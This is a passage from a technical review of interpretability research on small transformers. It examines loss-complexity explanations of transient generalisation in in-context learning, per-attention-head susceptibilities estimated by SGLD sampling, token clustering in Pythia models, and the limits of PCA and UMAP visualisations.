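The choice of predictions matters more than the number of sequences, since 16 sequences gave curves of broadly the same shape as 512. The third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence, made after the model has seen two to four examples, contribute most to the second component. So few examples can be enough to identify one of 128 memorised tasks, but not to determine the eight unknown numbers that ridge regression has to estimate. The first two predictions contribute most to the third component, and the later ones to the fourth.

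Using evenly spaced instead of log-spaced checkpoints had a much larger effect. For M = 16, only 26 of the 1,501 evenly spaced checkpoints come before the critical time, compared with about half of the log-spaced ones. Carroll and colleagues also smoothed the evenly spaced curves much less, so part of the visible difference may come from the smoothing.

Three smaller transformers, with one or four attention heads per layer, gave similar curves. Larger models needed slightly more tasks to stay at ridge.

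### A trade-off that shifts during training

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the Bayesian trade-off between loss and the LLC, in which more data shifts the preference from simpler solutions to more accurate ones. The shift takes more data when the gain in accuracy is small. If the memorising solution's LLC is 20 higher than the ridge solution's and its loss is 0.01 lower, the preference changes from ridge to memorising at about 19,800 examples. Halving the loss difference moves the change to about 42,600.

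This suggests that training should proceed differently in each range of M. With few tasks, memorising should have both a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge, so training should never favour ridge. With an intermediate number, memorising should be more accurate but more complex, so the model should learn ridge first and then switch to memorising. With many tasks, memorising should add so little accuracy and so much complexity that the model stays at ridge for the whole run.

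The measurements support the main parts of this explanation. Carroll and colleagues evaluated both formulas directly and found that the loss gap shrinks as M grows. Since the LLC depends on the architecture, they estimated it from trained models. For models that finish at the memorising solution, the estimate rises with M and overtakes the estimate for ridge at about the value of M where the detours begin.

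However, the estimate for the memorising solution stops rising once M exceeds 32, although a model that stores more tasks should be more complex. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these models only partly implement the memorising formula. The sampler also had not fully settled at the final checkpoints of some models with few tasks, and the comparison relies on checkpoints of this kind. The remaining drift was probably small, since it was below 2% for 22 of the 25 checkpoints they checked. This method cannot estimate the LLC of the memorising solution for large M, because no model reached that solution.

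LLC estimates during training give mixed support to the idea that a complex solution replaces a simple one near the critical time. The LLC jumps near that time, as expected, for some of the smaller intermediate values of M, but the jump is weak or absent for larger intermediate values. The LLC also falls late in training in all the models, which may hide a rise caused by memorisation.

The explanation also predicts that every model with finite M will eventually leave ridge, but those with at least 362 tasks did not, and Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about why. The models may lack the capacity to memorise so many tasks, need longer training, or have become less able to change. Ordinary training may also not follow the Bayesian rule closely enough for the prediction to hold.

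### Other accounts of the detour

A version of the trade-off that makes numerical predictions comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They treat a model's predictions as a weighted average of the two solutions. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = c N^(1−a) ΔL − ΔK,

where ΔL is the loss advantage of memorising and ΔK is its extra complexity. To measure complexity, they compress the code and data needed to write down each solution and raise the compressed size to a fitted power. Unlike the LLC, this doesn't require a trained model that implements the solution. The power and the constants a and c are the only three fitted numbers for a set of 11 training runs. On linear regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on average.

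Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over:

N* = (ΔK / cΔL)^(1/(1−a)).

Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that this time grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, and confirmed it in models that estimate the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. Carroll and colleagues' critical times fit this pattern only if time is measured in accumulated learning rate. When M increases eightfold, the critical time grows by a factor of 5.7 in steps but about 33 in accumulated learning rate. The comparison is loose, because N* marks the midpoint of the change, while the critical time marks the closest approach to ridge.

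Even with many tasks, the transformers in the urn experiments moved slowly towards memorising as training continued. If the regression models behave the same way, those trained on more than 362 tasks may stay at ridge only because they need more training. Carroll and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With 362, 512 and 724 tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest between 28,300 and 39,900 steps, long before the runs ended.

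Wurgaft and colleagues locate each model by comparing its distances to the two solutions, which gives a number from 0 at the generalising solution to 1 at the memorising one. This number is easier to interpret than a PC score, but computing it requires knowing both solutions in advance. Joint trajectory PCA can find an axis that nobody has identified beforehand, but someone still has to interpret it.

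*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on complexity. It models in-context learning and a rival strategy, which relies partly on memorised information, as both helping and competing with each other. The rival strategy usually dominates in the long run. When the researchers made the examples in the context match the query exactly, the rival lost this advantage and in-context learning persisted. The data can therefore determine whether a strategy is transient, which is also consistent with a loss–complexity account.

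*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves a simpler case exactly. Its single-layer linear attention model, trained on a fixed set of prompts, has a test loss that rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. The model's loss is a quadratic function of the relevant weights, so with weight decay it has only one minimum. A rise in the loss on new tasks therefore does not by itself show that a model has moved between two solutions. For the transformers, the evidence of such a move is their measured distances to ridge and to the memorising estimator.

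### Larger collections of runs

Comparisons in function space can cover far more varied models. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations. They placed 151,407 checkpoints in one space using a variant of PCA based on distances between probability distributions. Like Carroll and colleagues, they marked reference points, which here were the correct labels and a uniform guess over all classes.

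Networks learn at different speeds, so Mao and colleagues compared them by progress along the shortest path from the uniform guess to the correct labels rather than by training step. The networks followed similar paths despite different starting weights, and a larger network moved along nearly the same path as a smaller one of similar design, only faster. Architecture affected the path most. The overall results depended little on the choice of inputs, since 50 of the 50,000 training images were enough to preserve most of the distances.

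Three dimensions captured 76% of the "explained stress", which is different from the share of variance. A single random walk would score about 92% on this measure in three dimensions, although those dimensions would hold only 83% of its variance. The result is striking mainly because so many separate runs fit into the same few dimensions.

Kishino and colleagues recorded the log-probabilities that Pythia language models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights assigned to 10,000 texts at checkpoints during training. They subtracted each checkpoint's average over the texts so that a general improvement could not dominate the first component. In a joint PCA, the leading scores of all five model sizes followed similar paths, and the sizes differed in the later components. This suggests that models of different sizes go through similar broad changes, although Kishino and colleagues did not try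 to divide training into stages.

They also warn about plotting trajectories with t-SNE, a method that mainly preserves which points are close neighbours. In their t-SNE plots, the later training of one model looked like a spiral, but its period changed with the plotting settings, so they concluded that the spiral was mainly an artefact.

Repeated runs of the same model can show whether changes happen at a consistent time. *PolyPythias* (2025) divided Pythia runs into five states using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of switches between unobserved states. For each model size, most switches came at about the same step in every seed. Two seeds of the 410-million-parameter model took different routes, and both were also far from the other seeds in Kishino and colleagues' function space. Carroll and colleagues point out that joint trajectory PCA could be used for the same kind of comparison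 across seeds.

The method also works on measurements other than outputs. Baker and colleagues applied it to susceptibilities over training, and three components explained 98% of the variance. The first explained 86% and involved all the attention heads, so most of that 98% reflects a change common to every head.

The Pythia runs also help to decide which random walk is a fair null for function-space trajectories late in training. In an ordinary random walk, the squared distance from an earlier point grows in proportion to the time elapsed. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance in the Pythia models' weights grew roughly this way, as time to the power of 0.8 to 1.1. In function space, the power was only 0.15 to 0.33. An ordinary random walk is therefore a poor null for late changes in outputs, and one that is pulled back towards a centre would be a closer match. These late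 measurements don't apply to the transient ridge turns, which come early in training.

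## How a component's response to a data shift is defined and estimated

A whole model is a single point in function space, so a turn in its trajectory cannot show which attention head is responsible. Susceptibilities can be estimated for each head separately, from a single checkpoint. Baker and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) derive them in a few steps, and Elliott and Murfet give a longer derivation.

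### From a data shift to a covariance

Let q be the distribution of the training text and q′ a probe distribution, for example text from GitHub. Mixing a fraction h of the probe into the training data gives

qₕ = (1 − h)q + hq′.

The loss is an average over the data, so it mixes in the same proportions:

Lₕ(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w), with ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w),

where L′ is the loss on the probe data alone.

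Now choose an observable φ, a quantity that depends on the weights. Its average over the posterior for the mixed data is

⟨φ⟩ₕ = ∫ φ(w) exp{−nβLₕ(w)} π(w) dw / ∫ exp{−nβLₕ(w)} π(w) dw.

The factor π(w) contains everything that does not depend on the data, which in the localised posterior is the pull towards the checkpoint. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as the first trace of probe data goes in, divided by nβ:

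χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩ₕ/dh at h = 0.

Only the exponential depends on h, and differentiating it brings down a factor of −nβΔL(w) in both integrals. The quotient rule then gives

d⟨φ⟩ₕ/dh = −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ + nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩,

with all the averages on the right taken at h = 0. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Every average in this formula is taken over the original posterior, so there is no need to train a model on the mixed data or sample from the mixed posterior. A researcher samples models around the checkpoint and records φ and the probe loss for each one. Adding probe data would make the models that do relatively well on it slightly more probable. If those models also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ would rise, and the covariance across the samples gives the rate. The same samples can be used for any number of probe datasets.

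Physicists call this identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. For example, they use a magnet's random fluctuations in the absence of a field to calculate how it would respond to a weak one. Statisticians have used versions of the identity since the 1990s to study how posterior averages depend on the data and the prior.

The identity describes how the posterior responds to the data shift. A model trained from scratch on the mixed data might respond differently, so the covariance gives a prediction that retraining experiments have to test.

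### A quadratic example by both routes

A simple example is a model with one weight w, a training loss of a·w²/2 and a probe loss of b·(w − c)²/2. The probe loss is lowest at w = c, and b sets how steeply it rises on either side. The observable is the training loss itself, and the example leaves out the pull towards the checkpoint.

The direct route follows the posterior as h increases. The mixed loss is still quadratic, with second derivative a + h(b − a) and its minimum at

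mₕ = hbc/(a + h(b − a)).

The posterior is a bell curve centred on mₕ with variance 1/(nβ(a + h(b − a))), so the average training loss is

⟨φ⟩ₕ = (a/2) · [mₕ² + 1/(nβ(a + h(b − a)))].

Since mₕ is proportional to h for small h, its square contributes nothing to the slope at h = 0. The other term has slope −(b − a)/(2a·nβ), and dividing by nβ gives

χ = −(b − a)/(2a(nβ)²).

The covariance route stays at h = 0, where w has mean zero and variance 1/(nβa). The change in loss is

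ΔL = (b − a)w²/2 − bcw + bc²/2.

The covariance with the constant is zero, and so is the covariance of w² with w, because the bell curve is symmetric. The remaining term is a(b − a)/4 times the variance of w². That variance is 2/(nβa)², so the product is (b − a)/(2a(nβ)²). With the minus sign from the identity, the susceptibility is −(b − a)/(2a(nβ)²), the same answer as before. For a = 1, b = 3 and nβ = 10, it is −0.01.

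The susceptibility does not depend on the probe's preferred weight c. If b = a, the probe data differ from the training data only in where their optimum lies, and the susceptibility is zero however far away that optimum is. This observable therefore cannot detect a pure shift of the optimum at first order. If the observable were the weight itself, the susceptibility would be bc/(nβa), which does depend on c.

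The effect of a finite change in the data can differ greatly from the first-order prediction given by the susceptibility. With the same numbers and c = 2, the predicted effect of a 10% share of probe data is to lower the average training loss from 0.05 to 0.04. The loss actually rises to 0.167, because the squared shift mₕ² is much larger than the first-order effect at that share. In this example, the prediction has the right sign only when the probe share is below about 0.6%.

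In the example, the mixed loss is quadratic for every h, so the LLC stays at 1/2, yet the susceptibility is not zero. The common description of this susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC, which Baker and colleagues use, is therefore too loose. The LLC for the mixed data uses the mixed loss, whereas the susceptibility keeps the original loss as its observable. In their appendix, they connect the two for an observable that changes along with the data.

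Real losses are not exactly quadratic. If the training loss has an extra term Tw³/6, which makes it steeper on one side, the expansion in Elliott and Murfet's primer adds −bcT/(2a²(nβ)²) to the susceptibility, which then depends on c again. They argue that the structured responses found in language models are direct evidence of such asymmetric terms. This seems too strong, because the part of the response that comes from second derivatives can differ from token to token even though it averages to zero over the training data. The quadratic example also has a response of −0.01 with no cubic term.

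### Restricting the observable to one head

To study a single head, split the weights into the head's own weights v and all the others u. The component observable is

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) · [L(w) − L(w*)],

where w* = (u*, v*) is the checkpoint. The delta function fixes every weight outside the head at its checkpoint value, so the observable measures how much the loss rises when only this head's weights vary. Its average is, up to scaling, the head's weight-refined LLC.

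No ordinary sample from the full posterior has u exactly equal to u*, so the estimator needs two kinds of sample. In the head-only samples vₜ, SGLD moves just the head's weights. In the full samples wₛ, it moves all of them. The estimate is

χ̂ = −(1/r) Σₜ K(vₜ)ΔL(vₜ) + [(1/r) Σₜ K(vₜ)] · [(1/r′) Σₛ ΔL(wₛ)],

where K is the excess loss over the checkpoint, and r and r′ are the numbers of samples. Researchers compute K and ΔL on batches of text.

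Although this looks like a covariance, the two factors in the last product come from different clouds. It can be rewritten as

χ̂ = −Cov_head(K, ΔL) + k · (⟨ΔL⟩_all − ⟨ΔL⟩_head),

where k is the average excess loss in the head-only cloud. The covariance describes the head. The remaining term compares what happens to the probe loss when all the weights move with what happens when only the head's weights move, so part of it does not depend on which head is under study.

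The estimator also omits a constant factor for each head, the posterior density on the slice where only that head varies. This factor is the same for every token and dataset, so dividing each head's values by their standard deviation removes it. Without that step, the sizes of different heads' responses can't be compared. Comparing response sizes across datasets is also risky, because a probe dataset further from the training data is a larger shift.

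### What the sampler contributes

For the 3-million-weight language model, Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30, γ = 300 and four chains of 200 draws, and mixed in 10% probe data. Using 10% only makes the result a tenth as large. It does not introduce the error seen in the finite shift above, because they still sample from the original posterior and the loss is exactly linear in h.

The pull towards the checkpoint matters more. In the quadratic example it changes the susceptibility to

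χ = −a(b − a)/(2(nβa + γ)²),

so γ = 10 would reduce −0.01 to −0.0025. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the pull has more influence than the loss in every direction where the second derivative is below 10. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used nβ = 3 with the same γ for a Pythia model with 14 million weights, which raises that threshold to 100. In flatter directions the cloud is close to plain Gaussian noise, whatever the shape of the loss.

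Gordon and colleagues tested whether the loss affects the susceptibilities at nβ = 3 by setting nβ to zero, which leaves only the Gaussian noise. The resulting susceptibilities had low to moderate correlations with the originals, depending on the component, and distinguished less well between components. Their largest principal component accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 71% for the originals. So even at nβ = 3, the loss shapes the cloud enough to affect the results.

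Theory only partly justifies the estimate. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, proved that the covariance computed from a finite dataset approaches the one for the true data distribution as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero. The proof allows for losses with flat directions, where methods that invert the Hessian fail. However, it assumes exact samples from the posterior and does not address the bias of SGLD. The result also applies to large nβ, and it is not clear that nβ = 3 is large enough.

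A simpler justification applies to a given finite dataset. The covariance computed from that dataset is exactly the rate at which an average over its posterior changes when one example receives slightly more weight. This holds for any n and any model, although it also assumes exact posterior samples.

Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation and say the effect of the hyperparameters is poorly understood. They used plain SGLD, which in Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests could produce a plausible but wrong LLC with no sign of the error. Gordon and colleagues used a variant of SGLD that rescales each weight's step.

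### Expression and suppression

The probe can be as small as one token y after one context x. Its loss is ℓ(w) = −log p(y|x, w), and the per-token susceptibility of a head is

χ_xy = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L).

Averaging the per-token values over a probe dataset gives the susceptibility to that dataset, and averaging them over the training distribution gives zero. Baker and colleagues checked the first relationship. Across heads and datasets, the averaged per-token values had a correlation of 0.958 with the separately estimated dataset values. The fitted line had a slope of 9.8, compared with the 10 expected because the dataset estimates used 10% mixtures. This shows that the estimates are repeatable, but the check could not reveal a bias common to both.

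A dataset-level response can be near zero even when the responses to individual tokens are large. For the first head in the first layer, the positive per-token responses on a sample of web text added up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000. Web text makes up a large share of the training data, so mixing in more of it changes little overall.

If changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss also make the continuation y less likely, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. The head then seems to help predict y, and Baker and colleagues say that it expresses y. If the changes that raise the loss make y more likely, the susceptibility is positive, and they say that the head suppresses y.

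A positive susceptibility means that a token depends on the head less than the average token does. This includes tokens that the head opposes, but a positive value alone does not show that the head "suppresses" a token. Subtracting L sets the zero of the scale at the average token, not at the point where the head has no effect. Suppose the covariance of φ_C with the token's loss is 5 for one token, 1 for another and 2 on average. The susceptibilities are then −3 and +1, although damage to the head makes both tokens less likely. This interpretation applies only to the covariance within the head-only cloud, so the extra term in the estimator can change the sign.

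The sign of a token's susceptibility depends on context in sensible ways. For one first-layer head, "to" has positive susceptibility as an ordinary English word in scientific papers and negative susceptibility in LaTeX, where it is part of the command for an arrow. For one induction head, a forward slash has positive susceptibility in web addresses and negative susceptibility in constructions like "saving/committing".

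Per-token values can also explain why a head stands out on a dataset. One previous-token head has an unusually negative response to code, where spaces are very common. Its average susceptibility to the space token is −1.89, compared with −1.49 for another first-layer head. This difference on the space token accounts for about a third of the gap between the two heads in total negative susceptibility.

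Susceptibilities give different information about a head than switching it off does. Baker and colleagues switched off heads one at a time and recorded the change in each token's loss. This change had a negligible correlation with susceptibility for the two heads and two datasets they plotted. In one legal text, repeated phrases stood out in the susceptibilities of a second-layer head but not in the effects of switching it off.

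They also tested whether susceptibilities are related to heads' direct effects on logits. Multiplying a head's output weights by the matrix that produces the logits gives the amount each of its output directions adds to each token's score. If negative susceptibility meant that a head directly promotes a token, these amounts should have correlated with susceptibilities, but the correlations were tiny and the slopes had inconsistent signs. The test was coarse because it averaged over all contexts and all of a head's output directions, whether or not they were active, and it ignored effects that pass through later heads. The result rules out a simple shortcut for computing susceptibilities, but it does not show whether "expression" and "suppression" are good names.

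### The response matrix

A response matrix has one row for each probe (a dataset or a token in context) and one column for each head. Similar rows correspond to probes that the model treats alike, and similar columns correspond to heads that respond alike.

Elliott and Murfet show how such a matrix can recover a hidden layout. They simulated a square grid of 400 tiny magnets that each tend to align with their neighbours, and divided it into three regions. Region A filled the left half, and B and C sat one above the other on the right, with a wall between them. They chose two magnets in each region as probes and computed the covariance of each probe with the total magnetisation of each region.

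Every probe had its highest covariance, between about 25 and 41, with its own region. Probes in B had covariances of only 0 to 1 with C, as did probes in C with B. Both groups had moderate covariances of 11 to 16 with A, the only route between B and C. The matrix therefore revealed the wall, although the calculation did not use its location. The regions were given in advance, and the samples came from a well-understood simulation. With a neural network, researchers have to choose the components, and the sampling is less certain.

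For the 3-million-weight model, Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets. They standardised each head's column and applied PCA to the eight heads of one layer at a time.

| Component | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Tokens with high scores | Tokens with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeats, closing brackets | Word starts, spaces |
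| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings | Induction patterns |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Differs between layers | Closing brackets |

The first component has nearly equal loadings on all the heads. Baker and colleagues interpret it as word segmentation because it mostly separates tokens that start a word from tokens that end one.

The extra term in the estimator may also contribute to this shared component. For a single token, it measures how much more the loss rises, relative to the average, when all the weights move than when only one head's weights move. If moving one head barely changes the token's loss, this difference is almost the same for every head, so the term would add nearly the same pattern to every column. It would be positive for tokens whose loss is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, and word endings and repeated phrases are plausible candidates. Baker and colleagues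 do not report the size of this term. Taking both averages from the head-only cloud would remove the term and show how much of the first component remains.

### What the remaining few per cent can carry

In layer 1, the second component accounts for 0.39% of the variance. Its typical effect on a head's susceptibility is the square root of that share, or about 6% of the head's overall spread. In layer 0, this effect is about 14%.

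A contrast between heads can account for a small share of the variance and still have a strong effect on a few tokens. If it moved the heads' values by 0.4 standard deviations on one token in forty and had no effect on the rest, it would account for 0.4% of the variance. Induction patterns are a minority of tokens, so a contrast specific to them would account for only a small share.

The second component separates the heads into two groups that researchers had already identified by other methods. Its loadings are positive for the five heads of the induction circuit, which in this model includes the current-token head, and negative for all the others, including the six multigram heads in layer 1. If the signs were random but not all alike, the chance of an exact split like this would be less than 1% in each layer. The circuit's heads also had positive loadings in three other models trained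 from different seeds.

PCA recovered this known structure without labels for the heads. But naming the component required prior knowledge, because Baker and colleagues chose six patterns, including induction, and counted how often each occurred among the extreme tokens.

They conclude that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them. The evidence supports this grouping of heads better than it supports the claim that the two groups have opposite effects. The loadings of different components are orthogonal, and the first component is almost uniform, so the loadings of the second must sum to nearly zero. Some heads must therefore have positive loadings and others negative ones, whether or not their effects are opposed. The raw values for patent text show that induction tokens shift the multigram heads in the positive direction. They also shift one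 of the induction heads that way, by a smaller amount, so that head expresses induction only relative to the other heads.

The third component may hold too little variance to support much interpretation. If the variance left over by the first component were spread evenly over the other seven, each would hold about 0.67% in layer 0 and 0.12% in layer 1. The second component holds roughly three times that share in both layers, while the third holds close to it. Baker and colleagues link the third component to bracket matching because earlier experiments that switched off heads had suggested that three of the five with positive loadings match brackets. They acknowledge that the connection is less clear than for induction.

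The loadings changed little across ten new samples of tokens. This shows that there were enough tokens, but it does not test the noise from SGLD. The agreement between seeds is better evidence about that noise.

### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Baker and colleagues did not expect PCA alone to be enough for larger models, which learn many more patterns than there are useful principal components. Gordon and colleagues instead grouped the tokens. They took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text and computed 32 susceptibilities for each, one per component of the 14-million-weight Pythia model. They standardised each component's values across tokens, then subtracted each token's average over the components to remove the uniform response.

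They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out. They measured this by conductance, which is near 0 for an isolated group and about 1 for a random one. After discarding groups of fewer than 20 tokens and the dense mass in the middle, they had 510 clusters.

Many of these clusters group tokens by role instead of spelling. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. One cluster contains different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would". A language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers checked the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

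Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by breaking down the statistics of text into modes, each of which pairs a type of context with a type of continuation. A token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they should be close together. If the model has not learned a distinction, its response to the corresponding mode is near zero, and tokens on both sides of the distinction can share a cluster.

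For an outside comparison, they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. None were available for the 14-million-weight model, so they used features from its 70-million-weight relative. They counted a cluster as matched if one feature was unusually active on the target token, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of the sampled contexts. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match. Most matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from randomly chosen other clusters.

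The match is far better than chance, but general features may account for some of it. Many clusters consist of a single token, such as an opening bracket in one role, and a feature that is active on all brackets would match such a cluster whatever the bracket's role. Comparison with tokens from random clusters does not rule this out, so a stricter control would use the same token outside the cluster. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the match rate, since several features can be active on one token while each token belongs to only one cluster.

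The Gaussian-noise version of the measurement produced 288 clusters, which were smaller and contained less varied tokens. It no longer separated opening and closing quotation marks. Random changes to a component's weights are therefore enough to find more than half as many clusters, but some distinctions by role appear only when the loss shapes the cloud.

The same search found fewer than the original 510 clusters in every larger Pythia model, with 358 at 31 million weights and 249 at 1.4 billion. The larger models are unlikely to have learned fewer patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest instead that sampling is harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to more modes blur the groups. The original clusters remain recognisable in the larger models. When the researchers rebuilt the network of neighbours from each larger model's susceptibilities,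 these clusters still had much lower conductance than random groups.

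## Susceptibilities measured across training

A susceptibility estimated at one checkpoint describes how a head responds at that point in training. Repeating the estimate at many checkpoints gives one curve for each combination of head and dataset. Per-token susceptibilities instead give a cloud of points at each checkpoint. Each point is a token in context, and its coordinates are the responses of the individual heads.

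A boundary between stages could appear in a susceptibility curve as a change of sign, a sudden change of slope, or a training step at which heads that had moved together start to separate. In a cloud, it could appear as a group of tokens moving away from its neighbours, or as new spread in a direction where the cloud had been almost flat. So far, researchers have judged such changes by eye or compared them with boundaries from the LLC curve. The main studies don't define an automatic rule for finding these changes, comparable to the search for plateaus in the LLC curve.

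A rule for susceptibility curves would have to handle 208 of them, one for each pairing of 16 heads with 13 datasets, and at least one will be flat or turning at most checkpoints. The curves also depend on one another, because a head's susceptibility averages to zero over the whole training distribution at every checkpoint. A rise on one kind of text therefore requires a fall on another. The sign of a susceptibility is safer to compare across checkpoints than its size, because the estimator omits a positive factor that can change during training.

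### Per-head curves on 13 kinds of text

Baker and colleagues estimated the susceptibilities of every head in the 3-million-weight language model at 29 checkpoints, eleven of them in the first 1,000 steps. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart between steps 2,000 and 10,000, and 2,500 apart from there to step 20,000. Only two are in LM3, the stage in which previous-token heads develop.

The curves test whether the heads' responses depend on the kind of text, and the heads separate clearly on code. By the end of training, one previous-token head has a susceptibility between −0.05 and −0.06 on code, while another head in the same layer is slightly above zero. On web text, the susceptibilities stay small and close together. A clear separation between heads on one probe dataset can therefore nearly disappear on another.

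In the joint trajectory PCA of these curves, the second component accounts for 10.8% of the variance and separates a previous-token head from the six multigram heads in the second layer. The third accounts for only 1.6% and loads strongly on both induction heads. This broadly agrees with the grouping that Baker and colleagues found at the final checkpoint. They used the components to group the heads but did not look for turning points in the trajectories.

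### A cloud of tokens at four checkpoints

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used per-token susceptibilities to visualize one model at four points in training. They sampled 20,000 tokens in context from each of 13 datasets, which gives 260,000 points, each with 16 coordinates, one per attention head. They repeated the analysis on three more models trained from different random seeds.

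Wang and colleagues used UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) to arrange the 16-dimensional cloud of points in three dimensions, and printed flat views of the result. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, 45 in this case, and arranges the points in a few dimensions so that linked points stay close together. The colour of each point shows the pattern its token follows, such as a word start, a word ending, a number, a bracket or an induction pattern.

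| Step | Stage just completed | Arrangement of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | LM1 | A thin body with the patterns mixed together |
| 9,000 | LM3 | Some spacing tokens form a separate group; the main body is still mixed |
| 17,500 | LM4 | A thicker body with bands of different patterns; the spacing group has joined one end |
| 49,900 | LM5 | The spacing group is attached towards both ends |

The body is long and thin because the heads respond similarly to most tokens. Tokens with negative susceptibility on nearly every head are at one end, and tokens with positive susceptibility are at the other. The body's long axis is the first principal component, which accounts for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training.

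Wang and colleagues chose the four checkpoints to fit the stages that the LLC curve had already defined. The pictures therefore aren't evidence of where the boundaries are, since any four widely spaced checkpoints would probably look different from one another. There is also no picture between steps 900 and 9,000, which covers both LM2 and LM3.

Curves of the average susceptibility for each pattern, based on about 2 million tokens, partly fill this gap. The average for spacing tokens starts to fall in both layers at about step 1,000. Word starts move towards the negative end of the body before step 9,000, and word endings move towards the positive end.

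The average for induction patterns is small and negative until about step 2,000. It then rises slowly, and starts to rise rapidly some time before step 10,000. Earlier measurements of the induction circuit show similar timing. In those, the connection between the circuit's heads strengthens from about step 2,000, with an abrupt change of slope near step 8,500.

Susceptibility to induction patterns becomes more positive as the model learns induction, even though Wang and colleagues interpret positive values as suppression. Like Baker and colleagues, they hold that heads outside the induction circuit suppress these patterns. The rise might instead come from the extra term in the estimator. A prediction that needs several heads to work together is more easily damaged when all the weights move than when only one head's weights do, so this term would rise for every head as the circuit forms. In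 that case, the curve would still show when the model learns induction, but it would not show that any head suppresses these patterns.

The thickening of the body between steps 9,000 and 17,500 is also related to induction. It occurs along the second principal component, which explains a share of the variance among induction tokens that rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. If Wang and colleagues refitted the component at each checkpoint, part of this rise could come from the axis turning towards these tokens. The component's loadings are broadly positive in the first layer and negative in the second, so it is partly a contrast between layers. Within each layer, though, it distinguishes the induction circuit, as in Baker and colleagues' analysis.

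### The spacing fin

The separate group at step 9,000 was evidence of a structure that nobody had noticed in this model. The group consists of spaces and other spacing tokens that follow a run of spacing tokens, as in indented code. By the end of training, these tokens stick out from the main body like a fin. The number of preceding spacing tokens increases from the base of the fin to its rim, where some tokens follow hundreds of spacing tokens. The longest run in the sample was 665 tokens.

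Wang and colleagues infer that the model has learned to tell spacing tokens apart and count them, possibly using many heads, but they have not yet explained the mechanism. The evidence for counting is weaker than the evidence that the model treats these tokens differently. After a long run of spaces, another space is easy to predict, and a model that only grew more confident as the run continued could produce the same gradient without keeping a count. A more direct test would check whether the model ends a run at the correct length, for example to match the indentation of the line above.

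The structure may also depend on how the model divides text into tokens. Many spaces are separate tokens instead of part of the following word, so spacing tokens are unusually common, especially in code. *Patterning* (2026) reports experiments in which changes to the training data stunted the fin and grew a similar one for brackets.

All four seeds end training with a spacing fin. In two of the models, the fin separates from the body and later rejoins it, while in the other two it does not visibly separate. Wang and colleagues used the same four checkpoints for every seed, so they could have missed a short separation between checkpoints. On this evidence, training repeatably produces the fin, but the fin's separation is not a reliable marker of a developmental stage.

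### How UMAP can mislead

UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances between groups that are far apart. It also tends to spread points evenly, even when the original data vary in density. If the number of neighbours is set too low, it can break a continuous cloud into false clusters. The width of a gap or the thickness of a body in a UMAP plot may therefore not correspond to anything in the original data.

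Wang and colleagues redrew their UMAP plots with settings from 15 neighbours to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear in all of them. They also varied how tightly UMAP could pack points, which made little difference. The spacing group at step 9,000 stayed separate when they raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125.

These checks apply to one picture at a time. Pictures from different checkpoints are harder to compare, because each has its own arrangement and a position in one does not correspond to the same position in the next. Wang and colleagues also rescaled every head's values to the same spread before drawing each cloud, which hides any overall growth in the responses.

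Several findings do not rely on UMAP. The movements of word starts, word endings and induction patterns appear in the averages of the raw susceptibilities. The thickening appears in the variance shares. At step 900, the typical spread along the first principal component is at least nine times the spread along any other, and by the end of training it is six times the spread along the second. A plot of the first three components also shows induction patterns separating from other tokens.

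The fin is not visible in that plot, where its tokens sit in a dense cluster in the middle. Wang and colleagues conclude that the information separating these tokens is in the fourth and later components, which together account for only 1.6% of the variance. The raw averages change with the number of preceding spacing tokens, so the underlying difference is not an artifact of UMAP. But the evidence that the group separates and rejoins comes only from UMAP plots. Conductance, the score that Gordon and colleagues used to find clusters, could measure how isolated these tokens are at each checkpoint without relying on a plot.

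### Influence between training examples

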